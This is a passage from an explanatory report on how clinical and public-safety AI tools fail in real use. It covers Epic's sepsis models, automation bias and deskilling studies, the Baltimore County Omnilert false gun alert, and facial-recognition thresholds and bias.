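Epic disputed the conclusions. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*, the company said the analysis ignored the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. It also said the threshold was low, which would suit a rapid response team that wanted to check many patients, and that a higher threshold would give doctors and nurses fewer false alarms. It denied that the model was secret, saying customers could see its formula and inputs. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* adds that Epic pointed to a sample of 11,500 patients in which use of the system was associated with 4% lower mortality among those with sepsis.

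The point about the threshold is only a partial answer. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms, but the model would then miss more than the 67% of cases it already missed. Raising the threshold also couldn't improve the AUROC, which is calculated across all thresholds. The point about tuning was stronger, as results from the second version later suggested.

Michigan researchers studied the question again using records from about 77,000 adults. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) gives the model's AUROC for three sets of scores.

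| Scores included | AUROC |
|---|---|
| All scores during the stay | 0.87 |
| Only scores before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 |
| Only scores before a clinician ordered a blood culture | 0.53 |

Dutta and colleagues cite a lower figure from the same research, 0.47 for scores from before treatment began. Jenna Wiens, who co-led the work, suspected that some of the model's inputs reflected doctors' suspicions. The results fit that explanation but do not prove it, because patients are usually less ill early on and so harder for any model to rank.

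### What the second version changed

In 2022, Epic released a new version of its sepsis model. It combines many small decision trees and uses a standard clinical definition of sepsis, and hospitals can retrain it on their own patients. Dutta and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Currey and Tarabichi in which the new version reached an AUROC of 0.90 in an emergency department, compared with 0.77 for the first version.

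Wong and colleagues ran both versions on the same patients at their four health systems. The old model's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 and the new one's from 0.82 to 0.92. They then counted only scores from before a clinician first ordered antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test, which doctors often order when they suspect sepsis. The new model still reached 0.80 to 0.90, so the first version's steep fall was not inevitable. The new model's correct alerts typically came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the clinicians acted, depending on the health system.

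Staff at these hospitals could see the new model's alerts. An alert might prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, and the researchers' definition of sepsis included those orders. The alerts could therefore have helped create the cases they were counted as predicting. Wong and colleagues found no significant change in the number of sepsis cases after the switch, which makes a large effect unlikely. They would have preferred to run both versions silently, but the hospitals depended on the alerts.

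Dutta and colleagues avoided this problem by hiding the scores during their study of 198,494 hospital visits. They had trained the model on local patients, and they compared three common definitions of sepsis.

| Definition | Main use | Share of visits with sepsis | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Clinical research | 2.9% | 0.89 |
| SEP-1 | Hospital quality reports | 1.2% | 0.94 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health monitoring | 2.0% | 0.85 |

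A vendor and a hospital could honestly report AUROCs of 0.94 and 0.85 for the same model on the same patients if they defined sepsis differently. The definition also affects how useful the alerts look. SEP-1 gives the best AUROC, but only 1.2% of visits had sepsis by that definition, while the model flagged 21% of visits at a threshold of 9. At most about 6% of those alerts could therefore be right, compared with 11% under Sepsis-3.

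They also checked whether the model still depended on doctors' suspicions. Excluding scores from after a blood culture or intravenous antibiotics made little or no difference, so they conclude that the model no longer depends heavily on treatment. Under Sepsis-3, however, excluding scores from after the first lactate test lowered the AUROC from 0.89 to 0.75, which fits that conclusion less well. This exclusion also improved a separate measure of how often alerts are right, so the patients left in the comparison may have been quite different.

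The new version also has a problem with missing data. Epic advises hospitals to disregard first-hour scores for patients who do not yet have a blood count, because they are unreliable. Wong and colleagues had to exclude between 10% and 30% of sepsis cases for this reason. The share was highest in Michigan, where nearly a third of patients with sepsis had no reliable score before sepsis began, and faster lab results might help these patients more than a better model would.

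The evidence now favours the second version, especially after local training, though most of its alerts are still false. Epic told Wong and colleagues that by August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations were using the second version, but more than 100 still had the original.

### Equal scores in the laboratory

Two models can score the same on stored data but behave differently in use. Researchers call the cause underspecification, meaning that the data do not determine which of many possible models is right.

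Suppose that in a hospital's old records, a high lactate result (*x₁*) and an order for a blood culture (*x₂*) always occur together. Each has the value 1 if present and 0 if not. A simple model gives them the weights *w₁* and *w₂*:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

Since *x₁* and *x₂* are always equal in these records, every pair of weights that adds up to 1 produces the same scores. One model might put all its weight on the lactate result and another on the culture order, and no test on these records could distinguish them. Suppose a new ward records culture orders an hour late. For a patient with high lactate, the first model gives a score of 1 and the second gives 0. In a large neural network, chance details of training, such as random starting values, can determine which kind of model results.

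In Stanford's silent trial, the models that predicted abnormal sodium and platelet results both had an AUROC of 0.79 on stored data. On live cases, the platelet model scored 0.77 and the sodium model 0.71. The models had different tasks, so the comparison does not prove that underspecification caused the difference, but a team could not have predicted it from the stored-data scores.

### Faults that a cheaper test could have caught

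The Toronto team learned from a silent trial that its model was failing, but a replay could have exposed the file format problem in an afternoon. Testers could have sent 20 of the original scans through the clinic's live software and compared the new scores with the old ones, since the same scan should get the same score. Other faults also have simple checks.

| Fault | Earliest useful stage | Check |
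|---|---|---|
| Changed file format or units | Replay | Send old cases through the live software and compare the scores |
| Leakage | Stored data | Remove every entry made after the time of prediction, then test again |
| Misleading cue | Stored data | Count only scores from before clinicians acted |
| Underspecification | Stored data | Train the model several times with different random starting values, then compare the versions on altered cases |
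| Differences between hospitals | External validation | Test on each hospital's own patients |
| Changes over time | Silent trial, then monitoring after launch | Track inputs, alerts and outcomes every week |

The check for a misleading cue would have taken very little work in Epic's case. Michigan's hospital had already stored the scores, so the researchers only had to extract them and compare them with the times of the doctors' orders. Epic or any of its customers with similar records could have done the same years earlier.

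Leakage is harder to rule out on stored data than on live cases because recorded times can be misleading. For example, a blood result may be filed under the time the sample was taken, before the result was available. Even a short silent trial with too few patients to measure accuracy can show which fields are empty at the time of prediction.

No test in 2019 could have shown how COVID-19 would affect sepsis alerts. A hospital that tracked the share of its patients with an alert could have noticed the jump quickly. Doctors would still have needed to review some of the flagged patients before the hospital decided whether to raise the alert threshold, retrain the model or switch it off.

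## What goes wrong when people act on the output?

Silent trials can't show how people respond to a model's output, and their responses can make a system harmful even when the model is good. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) cites an alert for acute kidney injury that performed well on stored records but worsened patients' outcomes when doctors used it. Staff may accept wrong advice, stop answering alerts, struggle to fit the tool into their work, or lose skills they no longer practise. Their actions also change the records that developers later use to judge and retrain the model.

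### Accepting wrong advice

Automation bias can begin when people reasonably check a tool less closely once they have found it nearly always right. A radiologist may then accept a wrong suggestion, or take the lack of one as a sign that nothing is there.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating, on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. They believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

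| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The experiment shows that wrong advice can mislead even very experienced radiologists. It does not measure how many cancers they would miss in practice, because the suggestions were wrong far more often than those of products in clinical use and no patient depended on the answers.

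False AI marks misled inexperienced readers more than very experienced ones in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a study of nine readers and 20 brain scans. The false marks were on harmless features of the blood vessels in some of the scans. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as normal in 19 of 30 readings without the marks, but in only 7 of 30 with them. Very experienced readers rated them as normal in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the marks.

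AI can also mislead people by failing to mark an abnormality. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service read 60 examinations with and without AI. On the cases that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without AI and 39% with it. The study was small, and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors.

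Training does not reliably prevent automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate a language model's answers. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o if they wished. For half the doctors, the researchers put errors into three of the six suggestions.

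Doctors in the group with errors scored 73.3% for their reasoning, compared with 84.9% in the other group. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, scores on those cases were about 28 points lower. Only about 70% of the doctors consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the effect on those who read the errors may have been larger. Every doctor had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether it helped.

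A warning on the screen may work better. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial, gave 72 doctors with AI training six cases with suggestions from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, and a traffic light with an accuracy rating for each suggestion, averaged from three language models of different families. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). But the researchers had planted the errors, and the rating models may detect planted errors more easily than mistakes they would make themselves.

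Doctors sometimes respond to advice in ways other than accepting or rejecting it. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) tested a real model that recommends fluids and blood-pressure drugs for sepsis. On the records of 6,928 patients, the model's recommendations looked better overall than the original doctors' decisions, but did significantly worse in complex cases. The researchers then gave 228 US critical care doctors up to six complex cases each with one of three kinds of advice, and one case without advice. Five sepsis experts had already rated every possible treatment.

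| What the doctors saw | Optimal choices | Optimal choices if they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Doctors who saw a single recommendation did far better than the recommendation itself, but their improvement over unaided doctors was not statistically significant. When the recommendation was poor, they often adjusted it slightly, for example by choosing the next dose up, and ended up with a better plan. One wrote that the AI prompted more thought because "I felt like someone else was watching over me". Even so, doctors chose the exact treatment the AI recommended in 26.8% of cases, compared with 8.0% when they could not see the recommendation, and this increase was not significantly smaller when the advice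 was poor.

Sivaraman and colleagues expected lists of options to protect doctors' judgement, but the lists did not help. A hospital could not have predicted this from the model's accuracy, or by assuming that doctors would always follow its recommendations.

### Alerts that staff stop answering

Alert fatigue is the opposite problem. A nurse answers one alert after another, finds that most are false, and begins to respond later or dismiss them without looking. About 12% of the alerts from Epic's first sepsis model were right in Michigan. If alerts are independent, a nurse who answers ten of them has a 28% chance of finding no sepsis at all:

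0.88¹⁰ ≈ 0.28

For the patient, a correct alert that nobody answers is no better than a missed case. If *s* is the model's sensitivity and *a* is the share of correct alerts that staff act on, then:

system sensitivity = s × a

Suppose a hospital lowers its alert threshold, which raises the model's sensitivity from 80% to 90%. If the extra false alarms cause nurses to act on 70% of correct alerts instead of 90%, the system's sensitivity falls from 72% to 63%. A silent trial would show only the model's improvement.

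A better model can reduce the burden of false alarms. *Development and validation of a machine learning model* describes a sepsis model that five hospitals used for three weeks on 1,896 patients, of whom 98 had sepsis. It raised false alarms for 6% of patients without sepsis, compared with 30% for a commercial model that the organisation also used. Among these patients, those rates amount to about 108 and 539 false alarms. Fewer false alarms should mean less fatigue, but a hospital can confirm this only by recording how many alerts staff answer and how quickly.

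The timing of alerts matters as well as their number. *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine*, a 2026 review, describes interviews with 16 emergency clinicians who had used such a tool, and alert timing was one of the main problems they raised. An alert that arrives after the doctor has ordered treatment takes up the doctor's time and adds nothing, even though it counts as a success in the model's statistics.

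### A tool that does not fit the clinic

Thailand's health ministry wanted to screen 60% of people with diabetes each year for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. The country had about 4.5 million patients and only 200 retina specialists. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the images to an eye doctor for review. Google had a deep learning system that could grade the images on the spot. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses in eleven clinics that used the system.

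The system needed clear photographs, but nurses had many patients to see and often worked in rooms that were not dark enough. It rejected more than a fifth of the images. Patients whose images were rejected had to see a specialist elsewhere on another day, even if the nurse thought their eyes looked healthy, and some would have found the journey difficult. Slow internet connections also delayed uploads and kept people waiting.

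Refusing to grade a blurred photograph is a reasonable way to prevent wrong answers, but at these clinics it also created extra journeys and work. Developers could not have seen this by testing the model on stored images. A trial in one ordinary clinic, with its own lighting, camera and internet connection, would probably have exposed both problems within days.

A larger study in the Thai national screening programme, *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, ran from December 2018 to March 2020 and analysed 7,651 patients. The system was 94.7% accurate at detecting sight-threatening disease, and retina specialists checked every image as a safeguard. Screening led to referrals for 2,412 patients (31.5%), for reasons including disease, ungradable images and poor eyesight. An accurate model can still create a lot of work for a small number of specialists. Because the study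 tested the system with this check in place, a health service that wanted to drop the check would need new evidence.

### Losing the skill to work without it

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Detection software marks suspected growths on the screen. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) cites a pooled analysis of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found at least one adenoma in 44.7% of patients with the software and 36.7% without it. It also cites an eye-tracking study in which doctors' eyes moved around the screen less when the software was on. If doctors get used to waiting for a mark, they might search less thoroughly when the software is off.

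*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) looked for a loss of skill among doctors at four Polish centres. The centres introduced detection software in late 2021, and it then switched on or off automatically depending on the day. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without the software in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. The 19 doctors, who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4%) and 145 of 648 after (22.4%).

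This was the first direct evidence that using AI might make doctors worse at a task that matters to patients, but other explanations are possible. The patients seen afterwards were slightly younger, and younger people have fewer adenomas, though the decline remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. Zhou points out that the researchers did not report how long doctors spent looking while withdrawing the camera, which also affects how many adenomas they find. A busier winter could also have led doctors to find fewer adenomas without any loss of skill.

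A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such decline. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the software, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The table shows the share of colonoscopies in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

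| Doctors | Before | With software | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The software helped only the inexperienced doctors. For the experienced ones, the odds of finding a polyp after the software was removed were 0.93 times the odds before (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). That range is consistent with a small loss of skill, but not with one as large as in Poland, where the adjusted figure was 0.69. The comparison is rough because the two studies counted different kinds of growths.

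Pedersen and colleagues suggest another reason for the difference. The Polish doctors were still using the software on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. A loss of attention might therefore fade after doctors stop using the software. That would reassure a hospital that abandons its software, but it would be less help if the software failed during a working day.

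The evidence on trainees is more encouraging. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had learned with the software later did better on their own, although the comparison included only six doctors. Overall, loss of skill is plausible and worth measuring, but researchers don't yet know how often it happens or how long it lasts.

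### When a prevented illness looks like a false alarm

When a correct alert leads to successful treatment, it can look like a false alarm. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes the same problem with predictions of hospital readmission.

Suppose 1,000 patients come to a hospital, and 100 of them would go into septic shock without early treatment. The model flags 200 patients, including 80 of those 100. Doctors treat everyone it flags, and early treatment prevents shock in 60 of the 80.

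| | If nobody acted on the alerts | After doctors act on them |
|---|---|---|
| Alert, then shock | 80 | 20 |
| Alert, no shock | 120 | 180 |
| No alert, shock | 20 | 20 |
| No alert, no shock | 780 | 780 |
| PPV | 40% | 10% |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 50% |

The model is the same in both columns, and its alerts have prevented shock in 60 people. An analyst who saw only the right-hand column might recommend switching the model off.

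Retraining on these records can make the model worse. Suppose the 200 flagged patients were those with high lactate, and the model raises an alert when a patient's risk is above 20%. Without the alerts, 80 of the 200 would have gone into shock, a risk of 40%. In the new records only 20 did, so the retrained model estimates their risk at 10% and stops raising alerts for high lactate. If doctors rely on the alerts, they stop treating these patients early, and the 60 cases of shock that early treatment had prevented return. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) uses the term "naive model replacement" for updating a model without allowing for the treatment it has caused.

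*Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care* (2023) simulated this problem with 130,000 intensive care admissions in New York and Boston. The researchers held sensitivity at 90% while varying how often doctors followed the model and how well treatment worked. A model that predicted deaths lost 9% to 39% in specificity after a single retraining. One model can also spoil the data for another. A new model for predicting deaths lost 8% to 15% in specificity if the hospital already had a model that helped doctors prevent kidney injury. These results are simulated, and hospitals rarely know how often doctors follow a model or how much their actions help.

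Acting on a prediction can also make it look right. If a model predicts that a patient will die and doctors therefore withhold treatment, the patient may die as a result.

*Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) compares several remedies. A hospital can hide the output for a random group of patients and measure the model on them. This gives a fair estimate, but it becomes hard to justify once staff believe the alerts help. Tracking whether patients do better overall is easier, but if they don't, the cause may be the treatment or staff ignoring the alerts, rather than the model.

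Ansari and colleagues propose estimating how many events the alerts prevented and adding them back. For PPV, this amounts to:

true PPV = observed PPV + (events prevented / alerts)

In the example, this gives 20/200 + 60/200, or 40%. The correction worked in simulations, but nobody can observe the 60 prevented cases. The hospital has to estimate that number from how well the treatment works, and a wrong estimate would give a wrong PPV. All of these methods also require the hospital to record which patients had an alert and what staff did about it.

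### Rehearsing with deliberate errors

A team can test how staff respond to a tool's output without risk to patients by using real staff and simulated patients. Festor and colleagues did this at Imperial College London with 38 intensive care doctors, in a room with a mannequin, a monitor, a paper chart and a researcher who played the nurse. Each doctor examined six simulated sepsis patients, chose doses of fluid and a blood-pressure drug, and then saw a recommendation that supposedly came from an AI tool. The researchers had written all six recommendations and made two of them unsafe, with extreme doses. The doctors could then change their own doses, and afterwards they said whether they would stop a machine from giving the recommended ones.

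The doctors would have stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations. The study's summary gives 92%, but that figure includes doctors who asked for a senior colleague's opinion. In half the unsafe cases, the "nurse" then tried up to three times to change the doctor's mind, and succeeded only 5% of the time. Eye-tracking glasses showed that doctors looked longer at unsafe recommendations than at safe ones, but did not pay more attention to the AI's explanations or check the patient's chart again.

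These results are encouraging, but the test was easy in some ways. The doses were extreme, the doctors had no time pressure, and they knew nobody had yet tried the tool on live patients. The doctors also stopped 29% of the safe recommendations. A hospital needs both figures, because staff who rejected everything would catch every error but gain nothing from the tool.

When researchers plant mistakes on purpose, known as seeded errors, they should have other experts confirm that each one really is an error. Festor's team did so, and the experts' ratings matched its own 93% of the time, according to *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*. Seeded errors should also be rare, since people who see one in every second case will start looking for them, but this makes tests longer. The 76 unsafe cases in the simulated ward gave a 95% confidence interval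 from 75% to 91%. If only one case in 20 contained an error, the team would need 1,520 cases for the same precision.

Simulation can also show how a tool fits into a shift. In the review of emergency medicine, only one of 20 studies had used a simulation before going live. In that study, 14 doctors in Japan used written cases to try a tool for detecting aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's main artery. The model's AUROC was 0.90, but the doctors worried about alert fatigue and disruption to their work.

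A small supervised pilot can then check whether people behave the same way with real patients. The invented hospital from the hazard analysis could plan its tests like this:

| Problem | Test in a simulated ward | Measure in a supervised pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | Include a few wrong outputs, and give other staff the same cases with no output | Time spent on each case, and how often staff override correct and incorrect outputs |
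| Alert fatigue | Run a full night shift at the highest expected alert rate | Share of alerts answered and time to reach the patient, week by week |
| Workflow misfit | Use the ward's own rooms, phones and network | Patients seen per hour, and cases sent elsewhere |
| Loss of skill | Stage a software failure without warning | Performance on planned days without the tool |
| Feedback | Simulate retraining on records changed by treatment | Every alert, the response to it and the outcome |

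An override rate is hard to interpret on its own. If staff change 2% of outputs, the model may be excellent or the staff may have stopped checking. Very short review times would suggest that they have stopped checking, but only a comparison with independently checked cases can show which explanation is right. The same kind of test can also include control room staff who dispatch ambulances or watch camera feeds.

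### Does a human in the loop make a system safe?

Developers often argue that an error will do no harm because a "human in the loop" makes the final decision. Some large studies of people working with AI support are reassuring. Besides the Swedish mammography trial and the colonoscopy trials, Sánchez describes a randomised study at four stroke centres, where automatic detection of blocked arteries and a group messaging service shortened the time to clot removal by about 11 minutes. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports non-randomised data from Denmark, where cancer detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 screens with AI support, while false positives fell from 2.39% to 1.63%.

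These results are compatible with the experiments on wrong advice. Suppose AI support helps radiologists find 8 more of every 100 cancers that the software marks, but causes them to overlook 32 more of every 100 that it misses. The loss is the one in the NHS eye-tracking study, and the gain is invented. If *e* is the share of cancers that the software misses, the change in the number found per 100 cancers is:

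8 × (1 − e) − 32 × e

The support helps overall as long as the software misses fewer than 20% of cancers. If it misses 10%, radiologists find 4 more per 100 cancers. But if it misses 40% of one rare type, they find 8 fewer per 100 cancers of that type. A trial could show an average benefit but include too few patients with the rare type to reveal the harm.

People can also fail to benefit from good advice. Sánchez describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 doctors worked through difficult written cases. Doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76%, those without it 74%, and GPT-4 alone 92%. Adding a doctor made the result worse in this test, although written cases leave out much of what doctors do. Sánchez suggests that support works best when checking is quick. A radiologist can look again at a marked spot in seconds, but checking a diagnosis may take as much thought as making one. No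 trial has tested this explanation directly.

The doctors on the simulated ward had good conditions for catching errors. They examined the patient and chose a dose before they saw the recommendation, they had as much time as they needed, and they could ask a senior colleague. They still let 17% of the extreme doses through, or 8% assuming every request for a second opinion would have stopped the dose. A nurse with six alerts an hour, no independent information and no authority to change the treatment has none of these advantages, so a hospital can't assume its staff would catch the same share of errors.

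## What does testing look like in policing and emergency response?

A false sepsis alert leads a nurse to examine a patient unnecessarily, but a false gun alert can put someone in danger. On 20 October 2025, police in Baltimore County, Maryland, responded to a false gun alert by pointing guns at a teenager who had been eating Doritos. The first officer arrived 19 minutes after the software raised the alert.

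Public safety systems are hard to test, partly because an error can quickly lead to force. The events they look for are also rare. A school may go for years without anyone showing a gun to a camera, so it can't measure sensitivity by waiting for real cases, as a hospital can with sepsis. Police also often never learn the right answer. Officers who scan a crowd for wanted people don't know how many walked past undetected, whereas hospitals usually find out whether a patient had sepsis. And the people harmed by an error, such as someone whom police stop by mistake, may have nothing to gain from the system, whereas a patient in a sepsis trial might benefit from an alert.

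### A gun alert that stayed alive after its cancellation

Omnilert, a company in Virginia, sells software called Gun Detect that searches video from ordinary security cameras for objects that look like firearms. Baltimore County introduced it in 2023 and had it in all its schools by spring 2024. Matthews (2026), in *What is Omnilalert?*, explains that Omnilert's monitoring staff review alerts above a set threshold before passing them to the schools. The district's safety staff then either cancel each alert or validate it and notify the police. Principals and other staff receive the same alerts and cancellations, but only for their information.

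Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the official timeline for the evening at Kenwood High School.

| Time | What people did | Status of the alert |
|---|---|---|
| 7:04 pm | Omnilert issued the alert | Awaiting review |
| 7:05–7:06 pm | Two school safety officials and a police representative looked at the images and cancelled the alert | Cancelled |
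| 7:17 pm | The principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct because school hours were over | Cancelled 11 minutes earlier |
| 7:23 pm | The first officer arrived, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon | Cancelled 17 minutes earlier |

The student, Taki Allen, told The Baltimore Banner that officers handcuffed him, bent him over the hood of a police car and searched him. They found only the snack bag.

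Maryland's Inspector General for Education investigated how a cancelled alert reached the police. According to The Baltimore Banner, the principal had opened the alert from a text message, paused the video and enlarged the image. The investigators found that someone zooming in on a phone could overlook the cancellation message. The principal noticed it only after speaking to police, who had already cleared the school grounds.

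The Baltimore Sun (2025) reported that Omnilert called the alert a false positive but said the system had responded as designed. That may be true, and the reactor software Leveson describes also worked as designed. The district had given its safety staff the power to cancel the alert, but it had also sent the picture to people who could phone the police themselves. An analyst who drew the control structure could have found this second route to an armed response before the system went live.

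People who handled the alert later also had less information than the safety staff. By the time officers set off, an uncertain judgement about an image had become a report of a person with a weapon. WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* reports that the inspector general also found that the school system loses control over alert notifications once police are involved. A cancellation therefore has to reach the dispatcher and the officers in the car as well as the school.

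The inspector general found that Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects its software flagged. Of the alerts that reached the schools between November 2023 and November 2025, fewer than 1% required a call to the police. At these rates, about 400 of every 10,000 flags would reach the schools, and fewer than four would require police. Some of the other alerts showed replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look, so not all of them were plain mistakes.

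These figures also cast doubt on the software's confidence scores. *Lawyers' Committee Files Lawsuit on Behalf of Black Students Detained and Searched* (Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, 2026) reports that the software gave the Kenwood alert a 90% probability of a gun. If that score were well calibrated, nine out of ten such alerts would show a real gun. The district needed police for so few alerts that either scores of 90% are very rare or they are far too high. The inspector general could have determined which by grouping past alerts by score.

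### What had anyone tested?

Omnilert's main public evidence of outside assessment is Gun Detect's full designation under the SAFETY Act, a US law that gives makers of anti-terrorism products some protection from liability. Omnilert (2025) announced the designation in March 2025, describing the process as rigorous and saying it took several years. By then, Baltimore County had been using the software for more than a year. A federal assessment of the product also does not cover how messages reach the principal of a particular school.

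There is less evidence that staff had practised. School officials told investigators that administrators had been trained in person before the system went live, but the inspector general could not verify this because nobody produced attendance records. A drill would have been easy to run. The district could have sent a staged alert after school hours, cancelled it two minutes later and checked whether anyone still tried to call the police. A single attempt would have counted as a failure. The precinct would have needed to know about the drill so that it sent nobody.

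The inspector general recommended that the district review how many people receive alerts, have staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, and train school leaders and police twice a year. Fifteen people had received the Kenwood alert, ten of them in the police department. Sending alerts to fewer people is probably the strongest of these measures, because it removes one way the error can happen instead of relying on people to remember a rule. Charles County, also in Maryland, sends alerts only to its security team, according to *Baltimore County school gun detection system mistook a bag of chips* (Griffin, 2025). The drawback is that if the security team misses a real gun, nobody else has the alert and can catch the mistake.

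A few weeks after the Kenwood incident, another Omnilert alert sent police to Parkville High School in the same county. WMAR's *AI gun detection system prompts false alarm at Baltimore County high school* reports that staff moved students while officers searched the building and found no weapon.

Missed guns are much harder to study than false alerts. In January 2025, a student at Antioch High School in Nashville shot and killed a 16-year-old girl. An injured student sued Omnilert and the system's installer in May 2026, alleging that the software was running but did not detect the handgun before the shooting. No court has ruled on those allegations. Omnilert's *Comparing the top AI weapons detection providers* warns that performance depends on camera resolution, mounting height, lighting and field of view. A school could test these factors by warning the police and neighbours, then having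 an adult carry a replica gun past each camera at several distances and times of day while the site is empty. The school would learn which cameras miss the replica, but not how often an attacker would keep a gun hidden until the last moment.

The Maryland Center for School Safety's *Study on Detecting Deadly Weapons in Public Middle and High Schools* (2025) found that four of the state's 24 school districts used AI video analysis to look for weapons and six were considering it. The study concludes that a human needs to verify every alert because no available system is fully accurate. This verification requires staff, and many districts told the centre that staffing was the main obstacle to using weapon detectors.

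The inspector general found no evidence that the software was biased against Black students such as Allen, reasoning that it examines objects and does not consider race. This does not rule out bias, because software can make more mistakes about one group without having race as an input, for example if cameras produce poorer images of darker skin or clothing. To check, investigators would need to compare false-alert rates between groups, adjusting for how many students from each pass the cameras. Allen's grandfather also suggested that the principal might not have called the police about white students, which no test of the software could settle.

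Allen and three other students sued Omnilert, the county, and school and police officials on 17 November 2026. They seek damages and a court order barring the county from using this or similar software until it has adequate procedures for verifying alerts, communicating cancellations and training staff, according to the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Omnilert* case page. The order would address the whole system and would not necessarily require a more accurate model.

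### How one setting changes who gets misidentified

Police use live facial recognition to compare passers-by with a watchlist, a set of photographs of people they are looking for. A camera films the street, and software gives each face a similarity score from 0 to 1 against every photograph on the list. If a score reaches a set threshold, an officer compares the two pictures and decides whether to stop the person.

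Police in London and South Wales knew from US laboratory tests that their facial recognition algorithm performed well, according to Science & Technology in Policing's *Operational Testing of Facial Recognition Technology* (2023). They asked Britain's National Physical Laboratory, which specialises in measurement, to test it in operational conditions. The laboratory tested live scanning and two tools for searching stored photographs (National Physical Laboratory, 2023).

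The software was NeoFace V4, made by the Japanese company NEC. A Metropolitan Police statement quoted by Sims in *Security Matters* says that, at a threshold of 0.6 or above, the software identified 89% of the people it should have matched. It falsely matched 0.017% of passers-by, or about one in 6,000. Computer Weekly adds that this rate applied to a watchlist of 10,000 pictures, and that a smaller list reduced it to one in 60,000.

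At a match threshold of 0.6, the National Physical Laboratory (NPL) found no statistically significant difference in performance between ethnic groups or between men and women. At 0.58 and 0.56, there were more false matches, and Black people were significantly more likely to be affected, according to Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition*. An officer who lowered the threshold slightly to find more wanted people could therefore cause a system that had passed its fairness test at 0.6 to misidentify Black people disproportionately.

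Even the result at 0.6 should be interpreted cautiously, because a test with very few errors has little power to detect differences between groups. If testers scanned 6,000 Black and 6,000 white passers-by, and the true false-match rates were one in 3,000 and one in 6,000 respectively, they would expect two false matches among the Black passers-by and one among the white. That difference could easily be chance, even though one group faces twice the risk. The imbalance at lower thresholds, where there were more errors, is a reason to suspect that some difference remains at 0.6. The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy, a research centre in Cambridge, welcomed the tests as independent scrutiny but said there was more to do to make use of the technology fair and accountable.

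The results also apply only to the software tested. Science & Technology in Policing's *Fairness and Accuracy of Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition Algorithm* describes the NPL's later evaluation of a different live system. The NPL's test of a third product, which all UK forces use to search custody photographs in the Police National Database, found much larger differences. Quinn's *ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Police Facial Recognition Bias* gives false-positive rates of 5.5% for Black people, 4.0% for Asian people and 0.04% for white people. These searches take place after a crime, and a trained operator reviews the results. A false match therefore does not lead straight to a stop in the street, but it can still put an innocent person on a list of suspects.

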